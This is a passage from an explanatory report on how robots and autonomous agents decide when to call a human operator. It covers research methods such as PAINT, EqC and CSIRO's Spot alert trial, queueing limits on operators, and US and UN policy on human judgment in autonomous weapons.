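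Singi and colleagues tested HULA in small grid worlds. In two of them, the ground was slippery, so the agent moved in its chosen direction 45% of the time and otherwise in a random one. The expert's moves never slipped, so part of the expert's value was better control rather than better knowledge. In the third, the agent could see only the 5 × 5 squares around it and sometimes could not tell where it was.

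HULA was compared with agents that treated asking as an ordinary action with a penalty and learned when to take it, as Vandenhof's student does. In the slippery worlds, each of those agents called the expert about 70,000 times during training, which would take a person 39 hours to answer at two seconds per call. HULA made no calls during training. It did about as well as the other agents in a world with traps, and better than them in the world with limited vision when the agents could make three to eight calls.

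In the remaining world, which had a risky shortcut, the agents that had trained with the expert earned more reward than HULA. They had learned to head for the shortcut and ask for help there, while HULA planned as if it would always act alone and avoided many of the risky squares. Training without the expert saves the expert's time, but the agent can miss routes that are worth taking only with help.

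HULA trained and tested on the same maps, so these results do not show how the agent would behave in a new environment. A road that was always safe in training has a variance of zero, and the variance stays at zero even if someone later mines the road. The variance is also zero if the agent's policy always fails in the same way, even though an operator may know how to succeed.

### Asking after getting stuck

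Xie and colleagues developed PAINT (proactive agent interventions) so that a robot can ask for a different kind of help when it gets stuck, for example when the object a robot arm is handling falls off the table. They call such states irreversible, but these are not traps, because a person can put the object back.

The agent trains a network to estimate whether a state is reversible, and calls a person when the estimate falls below 0.5. The person resets the environment and labels some of the states the agent has just been through. The person only needs to label a few, because every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible. They can check the middle of the sequence, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. For a sequence of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 checks.

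The agent also learns to avoid these states, because training replaces their reward with a value slightly below the worst ordinary reward and counts that penalty for all future steps, as though the agent would stay stuck forever.

In simulation, PAINT needed 80 resets and about 1,000 labels from a person to learn to place a mug on a table, and 124 resets and about 2,100 labels to learn to insert a peg. That is about one reset every 25,000 steps, and up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods needed. A simulated running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets and 8,700 labels.

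PAINT learns to recognize a stuck state only from examples, so the robot has to get stuck first. Xie and colleagues warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the network may wrongly classify them as reversible and delay the call for help. In a maze, they also had the agent move at random after it detected that it was stuck, to collect more examples. Moving at random is safe for a robot in a harmless trench but not for a vehicle in a minefield.

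Such caution can also limit discovery. By the end of training in the maze, the network classified the path to the goal as safe and everything else as irreversible, including areas the agent could easily have left. Xie and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it reduces the area the agent explores, but it would also stop the scout from ever trying the unmapped riverbed.

### Giving the timing to a second agent

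By late 2026, researchers were using programs to do much of the operator's work in training real robots. In *UniIntervene++*, a robot arm learns five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel, while a second agent, the scheduler, decides what controls the arm. The scheduler can leave the learner in control, steer the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, or run a program that combines ready-made movements for the task. It learns the value of each choice by Q-learning, with a penalty for every use of assistance. A person can still take over if something dangerous happens.

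If assistance is reliable, a scheduler might never let the learner act, and so never measure its improvement. The system therefore periodically lets the learner act without help and measures its progress along the demonstrated path. If the learner does well several times in a row, the system lengthens the next unassisted periods. In a task where the arm moved a ring, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from 0% to 88%.

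After training, the robot succeeded in 89.7% of trials on average, compared with 83.7% for HIL-SERL, the method with frequent human interventions. People controlled the arm for 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. In the ring task, they controlled it for about 24 seconds of a 131-minute training run.

These figures count the time a person spent controlling the arm but not the time spent watching it, and someone had to be ready to intervene, especially early in training. The robot also depended on help during training, with people or programs assisting it on 56% of all steps. In the two tasks where the researchers removed the program of ready-made movements, the success rate was zero. Much of the knowledge an operator would have supplied was instead in code that somebody had to write beforehand.

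### A robot that checks its own planning

With Equilibrium Energy Control (EqC), a robot decides when to ask for advice by checking how it arrived at its plan. *EQC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a two-armed robot that plans 32 movements at a time. The robot starts from random numbers and improves them in three steps by climbing the slope of a learned function *E*, called the energy, which is higher for movements more like those in the demonstrations.

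Training also fixes how much energy the plan should gain as it gets closer to its final form. The robot's signal of doubt is the average difference between the actual gain and the expected one:

$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left|\frac{E(\hat x)-E(x_k)}{D} - C(\tau_k)\right|$$

Here *x*<sub>k</sub> is the plan after *k* of the *K* improvements, *x̂* is the final plan, and *D* is the squared distance between the first plan and the last. *C* is the gain that should remain when the plan has covered a fraction τ<sub>k</sub> of that distance. The robot carries out 16 movements, which takes about a second, and plans again. If *U* is above 0.2 three times in a row, the robot stops and an expert finishes the task. The robot then trains on a recording of what the expert did.

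Waiting for three warnings prevents many false alarms, but the robot keeps moving for at least two seconds after the first one. That delay hardly matters when the robot is folding a shirt, but a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second would cover at least 20 metres in that time.

In simulation, the signal detected 78% of failing runs and raised a false alarm in 8.5% of successful ones. These rates are good if failures are common, but if only one mission in 100 fails, 1,000 missions would produce about 8 correct alarms and 84 false ones.

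Zhang and colleagues also compared the signal with skilled operators who watched the same kind of robot and chose when to step in. Both methods collected the same number of rescues.

| Who or what chose the moment | Success at stacking blocks after 30 rescues | Success at folding a garment after 12 rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled operators | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Diff-DAgger, an earlier automatic signal | 80.0% | 81.7% |
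| EqC | 96.7% | 98.3% |

The robot started at 0% in stacking and 25% to 30% in folding. Each result averages three training runs with 20 trials each. In video examples, operators sometimes wanted to intervene when the robot would have recovered alone, and waited when it was about to fail. They could see the cloth but did not know what the policy could do next. The comparison measures how much the robot learned from the rescues, so it does not prove that EqC would also prevent damage better.

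On the real robot, EqC detected 42 of 44 failures. In the two it missed, the robot folded the garment so far upward that the garment nearly turned over. The plan was wrong but consistent with the energy function, so *U* stayed low. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the signal does not show whether an action is correct, and suggest adding a program that checks the result.

### When the expert is an AI model

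In one trial, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human expert with GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI. The model studied 18 recorded demonstrations of garment folding and wrote a program to control the robot. It then practised the whole task on the real robot, revising the program after each attempt, until it succeeded nearly every time. After that, it practised taking over when garments were already half-folded.

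When EqC next raised alarms, Astra adapted its program to the situation and finished the folding. After training on six of these rescues, the robot folded the garment alone in 20 of 20 trials, which raised its success rate from 30% to 100%. Six rescues by human experts had raised the rate to between 45% and 80%. The AI result comes from a single training run, and 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

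An AI expert does not get tired, and it could answer the tens of thousands of questions that some earlier methods require. If it runs on the vehicle, it also needs no radio link. But Astra became an expert through trial and error on the robot, which asking an expert was supposed to avoid. Trial and error was practical there because a garment can be laid flat again after a failed attempt, but someone preparing an AI expert for minefields would have to rely on simulation or on records of what people had done.

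An operator may also know things that are not in the vehicle's data, such as what the morning's aerial pictures showed or what a farmer said about the road. Astra, by contrast, learned from the same 18 demonstrations as the robot it was helping. If an agent and its expert each miss 10% of mines independently, both will miss 1% of them. If they share a blind spot, both can miss as many as 10%, in which case asking adds no protection.

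The expert's mistakes can also weaken the signal that would reveal them. EqC measures whether a plan fits the demonstrations, and every rescue by the expert becomes a new demonstration. If an AI expert repeatedly folded a sleeve the wrong way, the robot would learn the wrong fold and probably become less uncertain about it. Human experts can teach bad habits too, but a person who is present may notice the misfolded sleeve. If one program decides when to ask and another answers, there may be nobody present to notice that both are wrong.

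## A field robot that calls its operator

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested a robot that calls for help from people who are busy with something else. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot explored an outdoor site while its operator also checked pictures of objects it had detected. The robot had learned to call when it was unlikely to get much further alone and a person was likely to help. Agents that ask because they are uncertain, or because they are stuck like Xie and colleagues' robot arm, are designed on the assumption that the answer will help. Two earlier CSIRO studies had given reason to doubt that assumption.

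### Where people helped a team of robots

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied 16 search missions modelled on the Subterranean Challenge, a contest held by the US military research agency DARPA. Robots search an unknown course for objects such as ropes, drills and a dummy survivor. The team scores a point for each object it identifies and locates to within 5 metres.

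Four of the missions were hour-long runs in caves in Queensland. When the researchers analysed these runs, they found that the operators had driven the robots by remote control for only 3.6% of the time, so the robots might have managed alone. To find out, the researchers ran six pairs of half-hour missions at a CSIRO site. In each pair, an operator first led a team of three or four robots and then watched the robots search the same course by themselves. The operator still confirmed the finds in the second run because the object detectors raised many false alarms.

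With an operator in charge, the teams found 90 of 96 objects and covered about 11% more ground. The published total for the robots alone is 81 objects, but the mission records add up to 79. The higher figure apparently includes two objects that the operator confirmed after time ran out in mission 8.

| Missions | Found with an operator in charge (of 16) | Found by the robots alone (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
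| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |

Most of the operators' advantage came from one narrow passage. In mission 6, an added obstacle made part of the course hard to reach. One robot got past the obstacle, but its software generated no new task there and it did not continue. The operator was not allowed to intervene, but thought a couple of waypoints would probably have been enough. One well-timed call for help might therefore have closed much of the gap between the two conditions.

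The operators also handled new finds more slowly when they were directing robots. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a find and another 1 minute 41 seconds to report it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds when they only watched. Part of the difference probably comes from the order of the runs, since by the second run the operator had already seen many of the same objects in the same places. In the last pair of runs, both teams found everything, but the robots working alone finished four minutes sooner.

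Operators can also do damage by taking control. One operator recalled a cave run in which he and a colleague didn't trust the robots' autonomy, so they took control and rolled the robots, breaking hardware. The other operator said he had felt more need to intervene on a day when he was in a bad mood. Robots working alone needed three emergency stops and robots with an operator needed two, but these counts are too small to compare.

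The two operators were experts with about 100 missions each, but they still rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they were in charge. After watching the robots work alone, they said they would trust them more and intervene less. One also wanted "more of an alert system", because he learned of a motor fault only when he noticed a robot had stopped moving.

### Who answers the call

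Most operators will have less experience than these two. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 11 novices, 11 people with some background in robotics and 5 experienced operators supervised a simulated robot in four tunnels. Everyone watched the same recordings and could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The researchers then continued the simulation from that point to see how much more the robot explored.

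Novices stepped in earliest, usually because the robot had stopped or come close to a wall. Experienced operators gave it more time to free itself. The robot explored significantly more with help from experienced or intermediate operators than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into the narrow passage where it would get stuck. In another, the robot did better alone than with human help.

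Operators' confidence was a poor indicator of how well they helped. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. Most participants said they would rather the robot ask for help than have to notice trouble themselves.

These differences are less certain than the published significance levels suggest. The analysis treats all 108 runs as independent, although each person did four of them, and the experienced group had only five members.

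### A choice between carrying on and calling

The robot in the alert study repeatedly chooses whether to keep exploring or alert the operator. It does not ask a specific question, unlike the scout vehicle at a fork. The operator looks at the map and decides whether to place a waypoint. If the operator places one, the robot goes there and then resumes exploring by itself.

The robot decides whether to call its operator using data from its last 100 time steps, because a robot that is standing still may be planning its route or may have been stuck for a while. The data include its speed, its change of position, the area it has explored and the time since its last alert. It also uses local maps that show how difficult the nearby ground is to cross.

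A neural network turns this history into three outputs. One is a pair of *Q* values, for carrying on and for calling, and the robot takes the action with the higher value. Another predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the robot would do alone. The third predicts how much progress would follow if a person helped. These two side predictions do not decide anything directly. They share most of the network with the *Q* values, so learning to make them forces the network to pick up information that is useful for the decision. Training reduces the total

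$$L = L_Q + 0.5\,(L_{\text{help}} + L_{\text{auto}}) + L_{\text{CQL}}$$

where the first term is the error in the *Q* values and the next two are the errors in the side predictions. The last term makes the network cautious about actions that are rare in its training data.

The correct answers for the side predictions come from recordings. Jiang and colleagues measured helpfulness by how much the explored area grew after a person stepped in, and the robot's own ability by its progress when it was not following anyone's waypoint.

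### What the robot earns by calling

At each step, the robot earns 1 point if the explored area has grown and loses 1 if it has not. If it calls, the operator helps and the area then grows by Δ square metres, the reward is

$$r = 1 + \frac{10}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

If the area does not grow after the operator's help, the robot loses 1 point. If nobody responds and the robot makes progress anyway, it loses 1 point because the call was unnecessary. If nobody responds and it stays stuck, it earns 1 point because the call was justified.

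Under this formula, even a tiny gain in area earns about 6 points. A gain of 1 square metre earns 8.3, a gain of 5 earns 10.9, and the reward never exceeds 11. The robot therefore has a strong incentive to seek useful help over useless help, but almost none to seek a gain of 50 square metres over a gain of 5.

Unlike Vandenhof's reward, the formula has no penalty for using the operator's time. A robot that would have made progress anyway gets 1 point for continuing without a call and at least 6 for calling, provided that the operator responds and the area grows. In the experiments, the robot still called less often than a simple fixed rule did, possibly because of the unsuccessful calls in training and the caution term.

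### Learning from recordings

A real robot learning this policy by trial and error would have to stay silent in places where it needed help and call people thousands of times for no reason. Jiang and colleagues instead used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting during training. They cut 134 simulator episodes into more than 99,000 sequences. Because the robot was simulated, it damaged nothing when it got stuck on a slope or drove into a dead end.

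Like the GridWorld student that had never fallen into a pit, the network can badly overestimate the value of actions that rarely appear in its recordings. Conservative Q-learning, the method behind the caution term, therefore lowers its estimates for these actions.

The recordings come from the tunnel study, in which the robot never called anyone. People decided when to step in, and did so only once per run. To add variety, Jiang and colleagues trained two programs, one to place waypoints like the weaker participants and the other like the stronger ones, and used them to generate more examples of help. But none of this data can show how a person reacts to many alerts in a short time.

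### Three simpler rules

In simulation, the learned policy competed with three other ways of deciding when to call:

- The fixed threshold calls when the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or when the explored area has not grown for 10 seconds.
- The score rule uses the two side predictions directly. It calls when the predicted progress alone is below 0.2 and the predicted benefit of help is above 0.2.
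- LinUCB, a standard algorithm for repeated choices, estimates the immediate reward of each action and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It does not plan ahead.

The programs that imitated novices and experts played the operator in 100 runs on new maps. The second-to-last row shows results for the learned policy when trained without the side predictions.

| Method | Area with expert-like help (m²) | Area with novice-like help (m²) | Area per alert, expert-like (m²) | Area per alert, novice-like (m²) |
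|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 199.0 | 189.7 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Score rule | 218.6 | 205.4 | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 205.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Learned, no side predictions | 220.2 | 198.6 | 17.4 | 14.8 |
| Learned, full version | 232.0 | 217.0 | 21.1 | 16.7 |

The full version explored the most area with both kinds of operator, though only 3% to 5% more than LinUCB. It explored 14% to 17% more than the fixed threshold and called the operator much less often. With a novice-like operator, it made about 13 calls per run and the fixed threshold about 40, as estimated by dividing the area explored by the area per alert.

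Without the side predictions, the learned policy explored slightly less area than LinUCB, so planning ahead was not enough by itself. With novice-like help, adding only the prediction of the robot's own progress raised the area explored from 198.6 to 215.9 square metres, nearly the full improvement. When the helper is weak, the robot seems to benefit most from recognizing when it doesn't need help.

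The simulated operators, unlike real ones, answered at once. The programs that simulated them had also generated some of the training data. This probably gave the three methods that learned from that data an advantage over the fixed threshold.

A robot that makes progress after a call might have freed itself without help. Jiang and colleagues therefore picked 40 of the robot's states at random and replayed each one twice under closely matched conditions, once with help and once without. Help increased the area explored by an average of 7.7 square metres (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). Because the states were chosen at random, this result does not show whether the policy calls at the best moments.

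### Twenty operators and a real robot

For the outdoor trial, Jiang and colleagues used Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and recruited 20 people, mostly novices. Each supervised three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with the fixed threshold and one with the learned policy. The order was random, which avoids the practice effect that weakened the workload comparison in the airport simulator. Throughout each session, participants also had to accept or reject the robot's object detections.

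| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed threshold | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that succeeded | – | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (NASA Task Load Index) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 19% more than without alerts and 14% more than with the fixed threshold. These differences and the reductions in workload were statistically significant. The evidence for fewer alerts and a higher success rate is weaker, with *p*-values just below 0.05. Recovery time and trust did not differ significantly, and participants found the two kinds of alert about equally useful.

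The success rate partly reflects the smaller number of alerts. An alert counted as a success if the participant stepped in and the robot made progress before the next alert or the end of the session. The fixed threshold produced an alert about every 35 seconds and the learned policy about every 56 seconds, which left more time for both to happen. Multiplying the averages gives roughly eight successful alerts per session with the fixed threshold and seven with the learned policy, while unsuccessful alerts fell from roughly nine to four. The main benefit of the learned policy may therefore have been a reduction in useless alerts.

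Much of the drop in workload also came simply from having alerts, since nearly two thirds of it already appeared with the fixed threshold. Participants said it was hard to watch several panels at once and that alerts helped most when they were focused on the object checks. The published measures do not include the accuracy of those checks, so the robot could have done better partly because participants did worse on them.

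The side predictions worked outdoors even though the network was trained only in simulation. Their typical error was about 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. The robot called its operator mostly when it predicted it would make little progress alone, and in those situations it called more often when it predicted that help would be useful.

All this took place at one site, with one robot and one kind of task. Jiang and colleagues also say that their alerts support novices without making experts perform worse in real-time missions. The claim about experts rests on the simulation, because the trial included too few experienced operators to test it. The ten-minute sessions also can't show whether people start to ignore alerts after several hours.

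### One operator and many robots

An army would want one person to supervise more than one robot. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes DARPA exercises in which a single commander directed a swarm of 100 ground and aerial robots. Oregon State University compares the commanders to a quarterback, because they picked a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments rather than steering individual vehicles. In the final exercise, the commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but they still completed the missions. These periods must have been short, since IEEE Spectrum reports that commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time in one demanding multi-day exercise.

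Individual calls for help would not work at that scale. If each of 100 robots called as often as Spot did with the learned policy, the commander would receive about 107 alerts a minute. Even four robots would produce one every 14 seconds, and one of Robinson and colleagues' operators said he could do nothing else once he picked up the joystick. The robots would need a way to decide which call matters most. Jiang and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

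### Stuck robots and endangered ones

A misplaced waypoint delayed the participants slightly. Nobody tried to deceive the robot or jam its radio, and no operator had to decide whether to use a weapon. The researchers could also let the robot explore the site alone beforehand to find where its software performed poorly, which an army cannot do on enemy ground.

The robot's reward is also a poor match for military danger. It counts newly explored ground and has no separate penalty for damage, so the robot learns to call when it is making little progress. Suppose the scout vehicle used the same policy and came to a flat, open minefield. The explored area would grow every second and the predicted progress without the operator's help would be high, so the scout would have no reason to call before it hit a mine.

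The robot's operator might not be watching either. Alerts let people give more attention to other work, and Jiang and colleagues warn that operators who rarely hear from a robot can lose track of its situation. They did not measure whether this happened in their trial. An operator who has learned that the robot calls when it needs help may assume the field is safe when it doesn't call.

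## Drone operators in Ukraine and the limits of asking

In Ukraine, unlike in CSIRO's outdoor trial, the enemy hunts drone operators and jams their signals, so a machine that asks for advice may get its answer too late or not at all. The armies there mainly respond by automating part of the job, which is different from teaching machines when to ask.

### Which machines need an operator

Full autonomy is still rare, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. An operator controls or supervises most systems, and automation handles the final approach to a target, navigation through jamming or collision avoidance. The table lists the article's examples from Ukraine and two from Just Security, Operation Spiderweb and the V2U.

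| System | What people do | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Ukrainian ground robots | Control them remotely and reload them | Carries out commands |
| Ukrainian quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Choose the final targets on a screen | Adjusts its course after losing the radio link, identifies and ranks targets, detonates on impact |
| Avengers, Ukrainian targeting software | Check the targets and allocate munitions | Finds possible targets in drone and camera footage |
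| Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone | Supervise, without approving each interception | Detects and destroys incoming drones |
| V2U, a Russian attack drone | Nothing after launch, according to Ukrainian intelligence | Reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets |

Neither article describes a system that learns from rewards, or one that judges its own uncertainty and consults an operator when that uncertainty is high, but both give too little detail about the software to rule this out. A drone can steer towards a chosen target without reinforcement learning, so the table shows ordinary automation and is not evidence that the methods in the earlier sections work in war.

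The agents that Danesh and colleagues tested hand control to an expert when they are uncertain, but a drone with automatic guidance takes control from its pilot when the link fails, whether or not the situation is familiar.

### Losing operators, links and time

According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment. The article names neither brigade, and these are probably extreme cases, so they can't be used to estimate the average loss. The article also says that frontline units are at 50% to 60% of their authorized strength and that evacuating wounded soldiers takes 24 to 72 hours, which suggests that a brigade cannot quickly replace the operators it loses.

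Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to take drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous. Working from a distance protects the operator but makes the mission depend even more on the communications link with the drone.

Remote control can still work at the front. According to the article, Ukrainian ground robots held positions for 45 days in late 2025 while operators controlled them from safe locations and crews reloaded them every 48 hours. The article does not record how often the robots lost contact. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can continue without a radio link, which is indirect evidence that both countries expect to lose the link.

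The number of targets is another limit. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds. If a person took 30 seconds to check each one, this would be 100 hours of work, which three people could manage. At five minutes each, it would be 1,000 hours, or full-time work for 25 people. Checking this many targets is therefore possible with enough staff, but the article warns that exhausted people will approve recommendations they can no longer properly assess. That risk depends on staffing and on how many targets appear at once, which we can't tell from a weekly total.

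Interception leaves even less time. The article argues that if a person had to approve every interception during a mass drone attack, more soldiers and civilians could die than if a supervised system fired within fractions of a second under preset rules.

### One operator and several vehicles

An operator who is safe, alert and in contact can still answer too late. Suppose one operator answers questions from several unarmed scout vehicles, one question at a time. Each answer takes 30 seconds on average. The vehicle then drives for an average of four minutes before it sends another question, and stops until the operator answers.

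If both times vary randomly in the way queueing theory usually assumes (an exponential distribution), the average time *R* from question to answer, in seconds, follows from

$$R_n = 30\,(1+Q_{n-1}), \qquad Q_n = \frac{n\,R_n}{240+R_n}$$

where *n* is the number of vehicles and *Q* is the average number that are waiting for or receiving an answer. A single vehicle never has to queue, so *Q*<sub>0</sub> is 0 and *R*<sub>1</sub> is 30. That gives a *Q*<sub>1</sub> of about 0.11, which makes *R*<sub>2</sub> about 33 seconds, and so on.

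| Vehicles | Average time to an answer | Operator's time spent answering | Each vehicle's time spent standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 42 seconds | 43% | 15% |
| 8 | 74 seconds | 76% | 24% |
| 12 | 140 seconds | 95% | 37% |
| 16 | 242 seconds | Over 99% | 50% |

Suppose a vehicle standing still has a 1% chance per minute of being found and destroyed. Driving on without advice carries a 2% chance of losing the vehicle, and the operator's answer removes this risk. Asking is then safer than acting alone if the answer takes less than two minutes on average. With 11 vehicles, the average answer takes 119 seconds, so asking is barely worthwhile. With 12, waiting carries a 2.3% risk, so driving on is safer. If enemy drones are overhead and the risk of standing still rises to 4% a minute, asking is no safer than driving on, even when the operator has only one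 vehicle to advise.

The averages also hold only if the vehicles ask independently. An attack or the end of jamming could prompt them all to ask at once. If eight vehicles do so, the average time to an answer is 135 seconds instead of 74, and the last vehicle waits four minutes.

When vehicles ask fewer questions, every vehicle in the queue waits less for an answer. If each of 12 vehicles drives for eight minutes between questions instead of four, the average time to an answer falls from 140 seconds to 67. This is a strong argument for learning when to ask. Vandenhof's fixed penalty for each question would not reflect this benefit, which depends on how many other vehicles are waiting.

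A vehicle may also be unable to detect whether its question reached the operator. Suppose four vehicles share the operator and each drives on after two minutes without a reply. If standing still carries a 1% risk per minute, asking is safer than driving on at once only if the link works more than about 60% of the time. Below that, the risk from waiting for replies that never come outweighs the benefit of the answers.

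A system could instead adjust how much it does alone. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a person and a program that together weigh the military value of a strike against harm to civilians. The program's authority changes at the rate

$$\dot U = 0.45\,T + 0.35\,S - 0.25\,\sigma$$

where *T* is the person's trust in it, *S* is how far the two share the same picture of the situation, and σ is uncertainty. With the starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, authority rises by 0.18 per unit of time. Uncertainty alone would have to triple before authority began to fall.

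The first 30 minutes of the simulated hour went well. Then trust collapsed, the program abruptly lost its authority, and the military advantage turned negative while the expected harm to civilians stayed high. The scenario was hypothetical and its settings were invented. The model also makes military advantage depend partly on the program's authority, so the result partly follows from that assumption.

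Another of its rules reduces both the program's authority and the number of incoming tasks when the person is overloaded. In a war, the enemy largely decides how many tasks arrive, and if only the program's authority is reduced, the overloaded person gets more work.

### When no answer comes

A machine that gets no answer can wait, withdraw, follow a plan that someone approved earlier, or act on its own judgement.

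| Fallback | Suitable if | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Standing still is safe and the link soon returns | The enemy can hold the vehicle in place by jamming it |
| Withdraw | The way back is still safe | The vehicle abandons its task |
| Follow a pre-approved plan | The planner foresaw the situation | The plan is out of date |
| Act on its own judgement | The vehicle judges unfamiliar situations well | The enemy can remove the human check by jamming |

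Suppose the link fails for ten minutes in the scout example. At a 1% risk per minute of losing the vehicle, waiting carries about a 10% risk, and driving three minutes back to the last place with a signal carries a 3% risk. Driving on looks best because the vehicle estimates the risk at 2% and would also complete the task. However, the vehicle had a question because the situation was unfamiliar, which is when its estimate is least reliable. If the true risk is 15%, driving on is the worst choice. Liaw and Plaut's agent would abstain, which here means waiting and accepting the 10% risk.

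A US Air Force test pilot explains in War on the Rocks that traditional uncrewed aircraft follow a fixed set of approved actions when they lose contact. Crews therefore know beforehand what the aircraft will do. The US Navy has worked on giving aircraft more detailed plans. Ceder (2026) describes a test in California in which operators sent an autonomous MQ-20 aircraft a mission plan of what to do and when, and the aircraft carried it out. A detailed plan reduces the number of questions, but someone has to think of the answers before departure, like the expert who gave the walking robot all its hints at the start.

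The best fallback also depends on what the machine was about to do. If a scout vehicle drives on without advice, its owner risks losing it. If an armed drone attacks without approval, it may kill the wrong people, whereas holding fire often means only a missed target. It would be reasonable to let a machine navigate alone while its link is jammed but not choose a new target. The restriction on targeting is harder to justify for an interceptor, because holding fire may let an attacking drone through.

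### What US policy requires of the operator

Just Security explains how Directive 3000.09, the 2023 Department of Defense policy from the first section, categorizes weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons fall in between, since they can act alone while a person watches and can step in.

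The directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgment has no formal definition. In 2016, US diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. The standard does not require constant control, so an operator can exercise judgment by choosing a group of targets before launch, even if the operator later loses contact with the weapon.

Just Security gives an example of this going wrong. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Asking the operator would help, but the link no longer works.

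The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump ordered changes. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the Pentagon had to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June and review it every year after that. The update was due in early September, but news coverage up to the beginning of December does not make clear whether the Pentagon issued it.

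According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the memo calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that respect the chain of command. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

US targeting doctrine had already changed in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on a future shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. According to the chapter, the speed of future wars may also require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does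 not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be accurate, since the chapter is about the future and the official was describing current practice.

Congress may put part of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would require human judgment without specifying what that means. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress.

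A system that asks for help needs someone to receive its questions, and it is also uncertain whether anyone will be monitoring these systems in use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

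The Pentagon is expanding its use of such systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. Vincent reported in December that an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

### The talks in Geneva

No international treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. According to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026), government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the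 end of 2026.

Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Outside the convention, 163 states had supported a UN resolution in October that called for negotiations on an instrument.

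The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. In *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an AP report published by WFTV, the ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. A weapon that kept learning in the field would be hard to justify under such a ban, because its behaviour could change after its last test.

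### Approving each action or supervising

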